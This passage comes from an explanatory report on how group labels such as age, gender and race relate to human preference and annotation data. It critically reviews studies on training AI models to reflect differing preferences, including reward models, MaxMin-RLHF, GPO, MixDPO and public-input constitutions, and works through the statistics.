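| Relational mobility predicts acceptance of sacrifice in three dilemmas | Claessens and colleagues reanalysed the same data | Held for Footbridge only |
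| Countries form three clusters, and the Southern one strongly favours women and the fit | None of these studies tested it | Open |
| Men and women, or old and young, differ in strength but not direction | None of these studies tested it | Open |

Bigman and Gray's samples come closest to being representative, but they are from the United States and Britain, which are both in the Western cluster, so the study can't show whether people in Brazil or France feel differently about sparing women. Bago and colleagues collected data in all three clusters, but they used dilemmas about rail cars and speedboats that didn't focus on the victims' gender or fitness. The evidence for the clusters therefore still depends on people who chose to visit one website between 2016 and 2017.

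A proper test would present the original car dilemmas to representative samples in countries from each cluster. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could also choose to treat both groups equally. If Southern participants favoured women more strongly than others did only when this option was missing, the clusters would differ in how people break ties.

The test would need many countries as well as many people. If countries typically differ by 4 percentage points from the average of their cluster, a comparison of two countries from each of two clusters would have a standard error of at least 4 points on the gap between the clusters, even with a million participants in each country. Using eight countries from each would reduce it to about 2. The Southern countries should also be as unlike each other as possible, such as Peru, France, Hungary and Mongolia, because eight neighbours in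 Latin America might provide little more information than one.

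## How much do group labels explain?

Suppose an analyst has ruled out chance, recruitment and question wording as explanations for a difference in preferences between younger and older people. Each group makes up half the population, and 55% of the younger people prefer answer A, compared with 45% of the older people.

Age still predicts any one person's choice poorly. Guessing A for every younger person and B for every older person would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If you pick one younger and one older person at random, they will make the same choice about half the time. In 30% of pairs the younger person prefers A and the older one B, as the averages suggest, but in 20% the reverse is true.

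Statisticians usually express this as a share of variance. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the average across everyone is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The group averages, 0.55 and 0.45, each lie 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Age therefore explains 0.0025/0.25, or 1%, of the variance. The other 99% is variation within age groups. With the larger gap from earlier (70% and 40%) and groups of equal size, age would explain about 9% of the variance, and guesses would be right 65% of the time.

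The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average. In the 55–45 example, assuming that a 60-year-old prefers B would be wrong 45% of the time. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

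A gap between groups that explains 1% of the variance in preferences can still matter for decisions about whole groups. If there are a million people in each age group, and 55% of the younger group and 45% of the older group prefer A to B, giving everyone A would suit one million people. Giving A to the younger group and B to the older group would suit 1.1 million.

### How much variation follows the labels

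Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to estimate how much of the variation in ratings is explained by the text being rated and how much by the raters' recorded traits. Across 10 datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a post is toxic or an email polite, the traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. For politeness, the traits explained 1.4%, the email itself explained 44%, and about 55% was unexplained. The 10.6% comes from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so it can't all be attributed to labels such as age and race.

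In the same paper, by contrast, traits explained 72% of the variation in how 2,728 Americans voted in a presidential election, although those traits also included attitudes and behaviour. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarization has made votes easier to predict, while rating a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

The figures for the 10 datasets could be too low because the regression assumes that a trait shifts ratings by the same amount on every text. If women rated half the texts one point higher than men did and the other half one point lower, gender would explain nothing in this analysis. The figures could also be too high because labels can fit a small sample by chance. About 260 people rated offensiveness in one of the datasets, and 20 meaningless labels would still account for about 8% of the differences between their average ratings.

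A group label can explain little of the variance despite a very large gap if the group is small. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels on tweets, found that 92% of the variance lay between tweets, which left 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If the comparison group called a tweet sexist half the time, annotators from Africa would do so about 6% of the time. Similarly, if 2% of people chose A at a rate of 20% and everyone else at a rate of 50%, the 30-point gap would explain only 0.7% of the variance. Still, an odds ratio as extreme as 0.06 often comes from a handful of people.

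### Can labels predict a person's answers?

The most striking result in favour of labels comes from *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023). They trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, not how any one of them would vote. In one dataset, three people had judged whether each social media post was offensive. Given only the post, the model had a mean squared error of 0.086. Adding one annotator's age, politics, race and gender reduced this to 0.033. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error fell from about 0.29 to 0.18.

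But the error stayed at 0.086 when the model received the details of all three annotators at once, even though the full list includes everything in the single profile. The improvement more likely came from repetition than from demographics. The single-profile version includes each post three times, once per annotator, with the same correct answer each time, and Wan and colleagues mention this oversampling as a possible reason for the improvement. If copies of a post ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could also have memorized the answer.

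Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested predictions about individuals, using 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people of whether comments were toxic. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate layer for each annotator, trained on that person's judgements. A second version added a layer for each group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. A third had the same group layers but assigned people to the groups at random.

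The model predicted no better with real groups than with random ones. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences was significant. The model had already learned from about 17 judgements per person on average, so the experiment shows that a label adds little once you know how someone has judged before, but not whether it helps when you have no earlier judgements from that person.

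*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographic information helps a language model predict individual people's ratings. The researchers combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 judgements by 2,614 people. They trained the model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the person's ID number.

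When the test involved new texts but familiar people, the demographic details helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Adding the details to the ID did not help further. When the people were new, adding the details to the text barely helped.

The researchers found that the details had helped with familiar people mainly when a person's combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description works as an ID number, and the model can use it to learn her personal habits. The details gave no consistent gain for people who shared their profile with many others.

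This is good evidence that labels are a poor substitute for knowing the person, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ. The safety data came from only 104 people, too few for a model to learn much about what older Black graduates, for example, have in common. The sentiment data came from 1,481 people, but all of them were over 50. Groups can also differ without labels improving accuracy. If 70% of one group and 55% of another call an email rude, "rude" is the best guess for both, so knowing the group doesn't change the prediction.

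The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences between datasets and model designs might explain the conflict. Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus* and concluded that the effect of identity depends on the task, appearing more often in judgements of hate speech or toxicity than in tasks such as rating how similar two words are.

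Giving a language model a group's label can make its predictions for that group worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 models to rate texts, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of a particular group, and compared the models' ratings with that group's real ratings. Without the instruction, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. The instruction moved the models closer to majority groups but further from minority ones, most of all when they rated offensiveness.

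In one of the paper's examples, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. A model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", as if women agreed with each other.

### Disagreement that no grouping removes

If the usual labels explain little, another grouping might explain more. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tried to find out how much disagreement any grouping could explain, including groupings nobody has recorded.

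They began with a measure of how far opinion about a comment splits into camps. Draw a bar chart of the ratings, find the tallest bar and move away from it in each direction. If opinion has a single peak, the bars never rise again. If it has a second peak, they do. The measure is

polarization = largest rise between neighbouring bars / height of the tallest bar

The table shows three imaginary comments, each with ten ratings.

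| People giving ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Largest rise | Tallest bar | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If gender causes the split, polarization should be lower within each gender than in the whole group. In the paper's simulated example, polarization is 0.62 for everyone, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men.

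The researchers then searched for the least polarized group of raters for each comment. With five raters, they checked all 16 possible groups of three or more. For comments with ten or more raters, they tried 1,000 random divisions instead. If even the least polarized group scores above zero, they call the remaining polarization "inherent polarization", because no trait, known or unknown, could pick out an unpolarized group.

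They found such comments in two datasets that typically had five or six raters per comment, but none in DICES, which had between 70 and 123. They suggest that a small set of raters may leave out a group in the population that would explain the split. They also point out that DICES is less polarized.

Arithmetic explains the zeros in DICES. Three people who give the same rating have a polarization of zero. On a five-point scale, any 11 people must include three who agree, since two people per rating makes only ten. The result is therefore always zero with 11 or more raters. DICES has only three answers (yes, unsure and no), so five raters are enough. Either three of them agree, or all three answers occur and one person from each makes a flat chart, which also scores zero. This is why the researchers still found zero when they randomly drew as few as five DICES raters. Finding three people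 out of 123 who agree doesn't explain why the other 120 are divided.

So having few raters per comment can certainly produce the unattributable part. But the published formula would rarely produce it, even with five raters on a five-point scale. The score stays above zero only if two raters choose one of the ratings 1, 3 and 5, two choose another, and one chooses the third. Random ratings would do this about 3% of the time. The paper describes the unattributable part as common, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, so the software may calculate something slightly different.

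The paper's advice on how many raters to use is more useful. Estimates of polarization became steadier as the number of raters per comment rose to about 20, and improved little after that. Measuring an average takes fewer raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of audio and text responses, found that three or four raters per audio clip gave moderately reliable ratings, and that good reliability took about nine.

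To test named groups, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare each group's average polarization with that of random groups of the same size:

score = (group's average − random average) / (1 − random average)

If random groups average 0.5 and women average 0.4, the score for women is −0.2, which under the formula means that women are less divided among themselves than a random group. The paper's text gives the opposite interpretation, in which a negative score means that a group is divided internally and a positive score means that it disagrees with outsiders. A score far from zero is evidence that a label matters, but this contradiction makes its sign hard to interpret.

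Race and gender probably account for some of the disagreement in these datasets, though not in the same way each time. The paper concludes that they consistently explain polarization, which is a stronger claim than its tables support. Race was significant in three of the four datasets and gender in two. The score for Black raters was −0.04 in one part of DICES and 0.09 in the other, so the effect changed direction within a single project. The largest significant score, 0.53 for transgender raters, is based on 31 observations.

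### Stable differences between individuals

The disagreement that group labels leave unexplained could be noise or the result of lasting differences between people. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such differences in two datasets in which four people judged the same items and explained their judgements in writing. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another in the first dataset and rated how closely two questions matched in meaning in the second.

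The researchers measured 20 features of the explanations, such as length and the frequency of words like "might". They then shuffled the four writers' names among the explanations of each item, and repeated this 5,000 times. The real differences between people were about 6 times the shuffled average in the first dataset and 17 times in the second. No shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones.

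A program could also recognise individual annotators from their answers. In the sentence dataset, it identified the right person 57% of the time from a single answer, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 answers. A single answer gave only a weak signal, but averaging strengthened it because each person kept the same habits.

Some of these habits concern writing style, and a person who writes long explanations doesn't necessarily want anything different from a chatbot. But their judgements also differed: in the question dataset, one person gave low scores 59% of the time, while another gave high scores 79% of the time. Four people per dataset are too few to show how much people in general differ, and Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to demographics.

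There is less evidence about how stable people's preferences between AI answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They were more likely to choose the same side if they had originally called one answer "much better" than if they had called it "slightly better". The slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded them from their model tests. This fits the kidney studies, in which people mostly changed their minds about close cases. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and no group label could explain that part of the variation.

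Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check for this before combining ratings. In their data, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would change some verdicts, because a majority of fewer people is less stable. The paper also warns that consistent annotators may still be judging different things, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive".

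### What the labels stand in for

A label can predict poorly because it is a proxy for something else that affects people's answers more directly. Age could easily be a proxy for experience with AI. In the following example, 60% of people who use chatbots daily prefer A, whatever their age, compared with 35% of everyone else.

| Age group | Use chatbots daily | Prefer A among daily users | Prefer A among others | Prefer A overall |
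|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| Older | 40% | 60% | 35% | 45% |

These are the same 55% and 45% as before. Age explains 1% of the variance, and daily use explains 6%. Guessing from daily use would be right 62% of the time, and adding age wouldn't improve the guess.

HUMAINE couldn't detect this because Petrova and colleagues didn't record experience with AI. If experience differs between age groups, their model would count any effect of it as an effect of age.

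Hu and Collier list several possible hidden causes besides life experiences, including personality, moral and political beliefs, and relationships with other people. Datasets don't record most of these. Some evidence suggests that such causes matter more than the usual labels. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. But researchers should be careful with attitudes that closely resemble the judgement they are meant to explain. If people who consider online abuse a serious problem also rate more comments as abusive, both answers may express little more than the same opinion.

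Finding the cause would change which people a developer treats as similar. In the example, a developer who went by age would give B to all older people, including the 40% who use chatbots daily, most of whom prefer A. Finding the cause would also help the developer predict whether the age gap will last. If older people began to use chatbots as much as younger people do, and their tastes changed accordingly, the gap would disappear and a model trained on it would be out of date. If the gap came from a lasting difference in values, it would remain.

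An analyst can start by comparing younger and older people who have the same amount of experience, which the CompanionSim data should allow. If the age gap disappears, experience is a plausible cause, but the comparison can't establish it. People might use chatbots daily because they already like A's style. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could recruit 200 older people who rarely use chatbots, ask a randomly chosen half to use one every day for a month, and have everyone compare A with B afterward. If daily use raises the preference for A from 35% to 60%, the 25-point difference would be more than three times its standard error.

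## What happens when a model is trained on group differences?

Developers often have to train a model before anyone has run such an experiment. The effect of an unexplained difference on the model's behaviour depends on how the training combines people's judgements.

### One reward model for everyone

By default, developers train one reward model on everyone's choices, so each group affects the model only in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose older people supply 5% of the votes, and an artifact overstates their support for answer A by 20 points. The artifact raises the pooled vote for A by only 1 point, but a real 20-point difference in the same group would be diluted just as much.

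The next stage of training can magnify what is left. Developers reward the chatbot for high-scoring answers and penalise it for moving away from the original model. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

odds of writing A rather than B = original odds × exp((a − b) / β)

where a and b are the reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, a common setting, and a model that originally writes A and B equally often. If the artifact moves the pooled vote for A from 49.5% to 50.5%, the trained model writes A 55% of the time instead of 45%. In the earlier example, changing the mix of two groups moved the vote from 58% to 46%. The trained model would then write A 17% of the time instead of 96%.

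Chakraborty and colleagues measured how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators in both groups.

| Majority to minority in the training data | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

The reward model loses most of its accuracy on the minority's choices by the time one group is twice as large as the other. At that ratio it predicts those choices no better than a coin flip, and at 10 to 1 it does worse than chance because it has learned the opposite preference.

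### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to ask what happens when some people choose a chatbot that everybody has to use. From the representative American sample of roughly 300 people, they drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each panel, they found the model with the highest average rating and calculated how well it would suit the whole sample and various parts of it. Their measures of welfare were the average rating and how often people preferred the model to the others on their screen. They also did the analysis for Britain.

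Smaller panels tended to pick worse models. A panel of 10 people gives each of the 21 models at most about 11 opening ratings, so if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a model's average has a standard error of about 9 points. With a panel of 100, the standard error would be about 3 points.

Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that left other people worse off. Models chosen by panels of American men suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Models chosen by panels of 100 White people suited the whole sample better than those chosen by mixed panels but suited non-White participants less well, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White panels.

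Some of this pattern would appear even if the groups had identical tastes, because the panels came from the same 300 people whose welfare the researchers measured. A mixed panel of 100 includes about 50 women. Their chance likes and dislikes count once when the panel picks a model and again in the measure of women's welfare. A panel of men has no such advantage. Anyone could estimate this effect from the released data by labelling half the participants "men" at random and repeating the analysis. If panels of actual men leave women much worse off than panels of randomly labelled "men" leave everyone else, the difference in taste is probably real.

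No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the American sample won about 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others, where chance would give about 25%. Disagreement among people of the same age and gender could explain this without any difference between groups. Still, any single model will leave many people preferring another.

### Training on one group's ratings

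Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of different groups. Their participants lived in the United States and Germany, but they compared groups by gender, politics and ethnicity and didn't train separate American and German models. For each comparison, they used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They trained seven language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot using preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses.

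Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Toxicity was about 3.5 percentage points lower after training on women's ratings than after training on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and about 5 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

The results for emotional awareness are easy to misread because Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the models trained on their ratings may simply have learned from higher ratings. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but that doesn't show which group's ratings they are closest to. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' ratings tend to be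 closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. If that applies here, a model trained on White participants' ratings could score higher even if Black participants preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings. Asking both groups to rate both models would show which one each group finds more emotionally aware.

It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to which individuals took part. The effects were statistically significant across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people. If the Black participants happened to be unusually generous, every model would reflect that. Researchers could test for this by training models on randomly shuffled groups. If models trained on two random halves of the participants often differ by 5 points, the comparison between Black and White participants shows very little.

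In another experiment, Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, using the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the unanimous set contained only about 260. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though an average also hides who disagreed. The advantage over majority voting therefore probably comes from using everybody's rating and has little to do with preserving minority views. Keeping every rating instead of the majority's also made more than twice as much difference as using women's ratings instead of men's.

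### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, tries to protect minorities by improving the model for whichever group it serves worst. The objective is to find the model π that maximises

(minimum over groups u of R_u(π)) − β × KL(π, original model)

R_u(π) is the average score that group u's own reward model gives to π's answers. KL measures how far π has moved from the original model. At each step, the training program finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score, so the group it targets can change during training.

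The method can find groups without demographic labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer chooses the number of groups, and as with the Moral Machine's clusters, the method will divide people into that many whether or not their preferences form natural groups.

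In the first test, the researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 to write film reviews, using preferences from two simulated groups. Group 1 supplied 80% of the preferences, with a sentiment classifier choosing the more positive reviews. Group 2 supplied the other 20% and always preferred the shorter text. GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but not short ones when trained with a single reward model, and learned to do both with MaxMin-RLHF.

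The second test used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators in three pairs of groups. The reward models sorted all the simulated users into the correct groups by the fourth round. GPT-4 then judged the trained chatbots against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. For the minority in each pair, chatbots trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of comparisons, while those trained with a single reward model, which had learned from a 10-to-1 mix, won 45% or 46%.

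That comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF because its reward models were trained on data split evenly between the groups. Compared with a single reward model also trained on an even split, its win rate was about 4 points higher on average for one group in each pair and 1 point higher for the other. These gains appeared for both groups in all three pairs, but they are small relative to the noise, since each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

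The tests show that the method can work when the groups are distinct and each has a consistent preference. Real demographic groups overlap far more, and nobody knows in advance what each one prefers.

Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero, which matters when the program compares groups. Suppose a chatbot's average score is 1.0 from Group 1's reward model and 0.5 from Group 2's, so Group 2 looks worse off. Adding 1 to every score from Group 2's reward model wouldn't change its predictions, but it would make Group 1 look worse off. Developers therefore need a common starting point, such as the original model, from which to measure each group's improvement.

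Even then, careless answers can make a group look neglected. In the earlier example, random clicking cut a group's measured preference from 70% to 64%. If those percentages were its preference for the new chatbot over the original, its Bradley-Terry gain would fall by about a third, from 0.85 to 0.58. MaxMin-RLHF might then keep optimizing for that group when the problem is the quality of its data.

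### When the worst-off group is an accident

Suppose ten groups are equally satisfied with a chatbot, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 6 points below the true value. With 50 groups, the gap would be about 9 points. A developer who trains for the group that appears worst off will be trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist, possibly at the expense of the other groups.

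More training doesn't correct the mistake. At every step, the program uses the same reward models to find the lowest-scoring group, and those models reflect the same chance differences in who took part.

Small groups are especially likely to come last by chance. Suppose there are nine groups of 2,500 people and one of 40, again all equally satisfied, and each person makes one choice between two answers. The small group will come last about 43% of the time, compared with 10% if all the groups were the same size. It will also come first about 43% of the time, but a worst-group objective uses only the last-place group, so the small group affects training only when chance puts it last.

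If a group came last only by chance, its score will rise by about 6 points on average when the developer surveys new people, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The developer might easily credit the training for the rise.

A developer can prevent this error by testing on people whose answers it didn't use for training or for picking the worst-off group. It has to hold out whole people, not just some of each person's ratings, because a model can learn the habits of individual raters. If the gap appears again among the held-out people, it is less likely to be due to luck in the first sample. Holding people out leaves a smaller sample for training. Splitting each group in half would increase the standard error from 4 points to about 5.7.

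Partial pooling, which shrinks each group's estimate toward the average, also helps. If the ten groups' true scores typically differ from the average by 3 points and the standard error is 4, it would reduce an observed gap of 6 points to about 2. A simpler rule is to act only on gaps that chance would rarely produce. If all ten groups are equally satisfied and the standard error is the same, the lowest estimate will be 10 or more points below the truth only about 5% of the time.

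Developers can also set a minimum group size. If each person makes one choice, a standard error of 4 points requires about 160 people per group, and 2 points requires about 625. But the smallest minorities then get no separate estimate. Developers can combine them with a larger group, which may not share their preferences.

In their October 2026 survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers also report the number of people in each group, hold out whole groups and questions, and check whether narrow groups give different results from broad ones on the same questions. They further recommend including questions on which groups barely differ. If a model gives different answers for older and younger people on those questions, it is producing a difference that the data don't show.

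None of these safeguards can detect selection bias or a misleading question. If the older people on a recruitment platform differ from older people in general, testing on a held-out group of them will appear to confirm the false difference.

### Learning a group from a few answers

Training a separate reward model for every group takes a lot of data. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tried to reduce the amount by training on many groups at once. Their method (GPO) adds a small predictor to a language model. The predictor is given a group's answers to some questions and trained to predict its answers to others. Once trained, it can predict a new group's answers from a handful of examples, without further training.

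Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys of 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. They trained the predictor on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, using 15 or 20 examples from each new group. GPO's predictions matched the groups' real answers better than the next-best method's did, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. Separate reward models did worse than directly training the language model on each group's answers. The researchers think this may be because the reward models overfitted the few examples.

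These results don't show how much GPO learned about what makes a group different. Every group answered the same questions, so the predictor had already seen other groups' answers to the test questions. If most groups answer alike, it could do well by repeating their average answer. None of the seven methods that Zhao and colleagues compared with GPO predicts that average. In their climate change example, GPO's predictions do change from group to group in the right direction, but one question isn't enough evidence. It would be easy to add the average of the training groups' answers as an eighth method.

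The American test also uses some of the same people for training and testing. Its 22 groups cover traits such as income, race, sex and political ideology, so each person belongs to several. If "women" is a test group, many of those women have already contributed to the training data as members of an income group. The 14 countries don't overlap in this way, which makes that result more convincing.

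GPO is trained to reproduce a group's answers, whatever caused them, so if an artifact affects the examples from a group, GPO will reproduce it along with the group's opinions. Training on other groups may reduce this effect, much as partial pooling does, because the predictor learns what groups' answers usually look like. The surveys used multiple-choice questions in English, so the experiment did not test whether the method works for judgements of long chatbot answers.

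### Training on individuals

Zhao and colleagues also tried GPO on individuals. They took 100 people from each of 15 surveys, trained on 40% of them and tested on the other 60%. For each person, the predictor was given answers to 12 questions and predicted the answers to the other 18. On all 15 topics, GPO did better than the other methods they tested.

Training on individuals' own choices avoids some of the problems with group labels. If daily chatbot use explains an age gap in preferences, a system trained this way doesn't need data on the person's age or the cause of the gap. It can match the style a 60-year-old prefers even if most people their age prefer another.

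The disadvantage is that there is much less data about each person. Twenty choices between two styles give an estimate of one person's preference with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the system still has to rely heavily on what other people chose. This may be one reason models trained on people's own ratings did only slightly better in the PRISM-X experiment than a model trained on everyone's. New users have no history and start with the default model, so developers still have to decide whose preferences shape it.

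### Letting the strength of preferences vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, propose a method that uses neither group labels nor personal histories. Ordinary DPO assumes that all preferences are equally strong. For each pair of answers, its penalty is

−log σ(β × d)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a lead in score into a probability, and d measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Imai and colleagues interpret β as the strength of the preference. MixDPO learns a range of values for β instead of using a fixed one, and averages σ(β × d) over them before taking the logarithm.

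For example, if d is 1 and β is always 2, the predicted chance of the person's choice is 88%. If β is equally likely to be 0.5, for someone who barely cares, or 3.5, for someone who cares a lot, the average β is still 2, but the predicted chance falls to 80%.

MixDPO can't represent people who want opposite things. β is always positive, so the method assumes that all judges have the same favourite and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. If 70% of one group and 40% of another choose answer A, MixDPO treats the second group's votes for B as a sign of weak preferences for A. It therefore never learns a separate rule for a group whose preferences are reversed, whether the reversal is real or unexplained. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model variation in strength, not direction.

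They tested the method on real people's choices from PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic HH, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness that has no demographic labels. They used two small models and two distributions for β, log-normal and gamma. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each model's answers after preference training to its answers before.

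| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO (log-normal) | MixDPO (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69% | 72% | 58% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 72% | 74% | 55% |

Five of the 12 differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains with Pythia, and the other two are the gamma version's large losses on Anthropic HH. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that MixDPO behaves like ordinary DPO when people's preferences are similar. The log-normal version looks safer, but its only significant gain was on PRISM.

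Imai and colleagues also examined demographic groups in PRISM, measuring how much more probable the trained model made the answers people chose than the ones they rejected. This margin was larger with MixDPO for every type of group they examined. But the penalty depends on β multiplied by d, so if training lowers β, the model needs larger margins to fit the same choices. So a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean the model ranks more of a group's choices correctly. The share it ranks correctly would be a better measure.

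With ordinary DPO, margins tended to be lower for education groups with few participants. One would expect this if the majority dominates training, but the test used only 425 examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 2% of them would have had eight or nine.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with disagreement

In their public-input projects, two leading AI companies mostly looked for agreement between people and didn't train on differences between demographic groups.

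In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults voted on principles and proposed their own, casting 38,252 votes. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools didn't allow the researchers to balance it by race.

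A program then grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues scored each principle by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in Group 1) × P(agree in Group 2)

The researchers took the highest-scoring principles until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.723. A principle with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 and is included. One with 95% and 70% support scores 0.67 and is excluded, even though about 82% of people support it if the groups are equally large. A principle needed at least about 72% support in each group to be included.

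This rule excludes principles that divide the two opinion groups, whatever the reason. But it can easily miss a demographic difference. Suppose older people make up a fifth of each opinion group, and in both groups 60% of them support a principle, compared with 91% of younger people. Support is then about 85% in each group, so the principle just about reaches the cut-off despite an age gap of 31 points.

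The score also depends on the number of groups. A principle with 85% support in each group scores 0.72 with two groups but would score 0.44 with five. Chance also affects the score. Each of the 275 statements left after moderation got about 140 votes, or 70 per opinion group if the groups were equally large, so the standard error on a score near the cut-off would be about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether quite a few principles were included.

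The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard one. The public model showed less bias than the standard model on nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing to answer. These tests don't show whether both opinion groups would have preferred the public model.

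OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort to improve the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

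Researchers and AI systems turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility. It considered only preferences that participants broadly shared and left disagreement between participants for future work. It also accepted that no single default will satisfy everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the ways the company gathers public feedback.

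OpenAI later released data that preserve more of the disagreement. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote criteria for a good answer to each prompt and rated criteria from −10 to 10. The full version contains about 15,000 criteria, some of them conflicting, for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to provide Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

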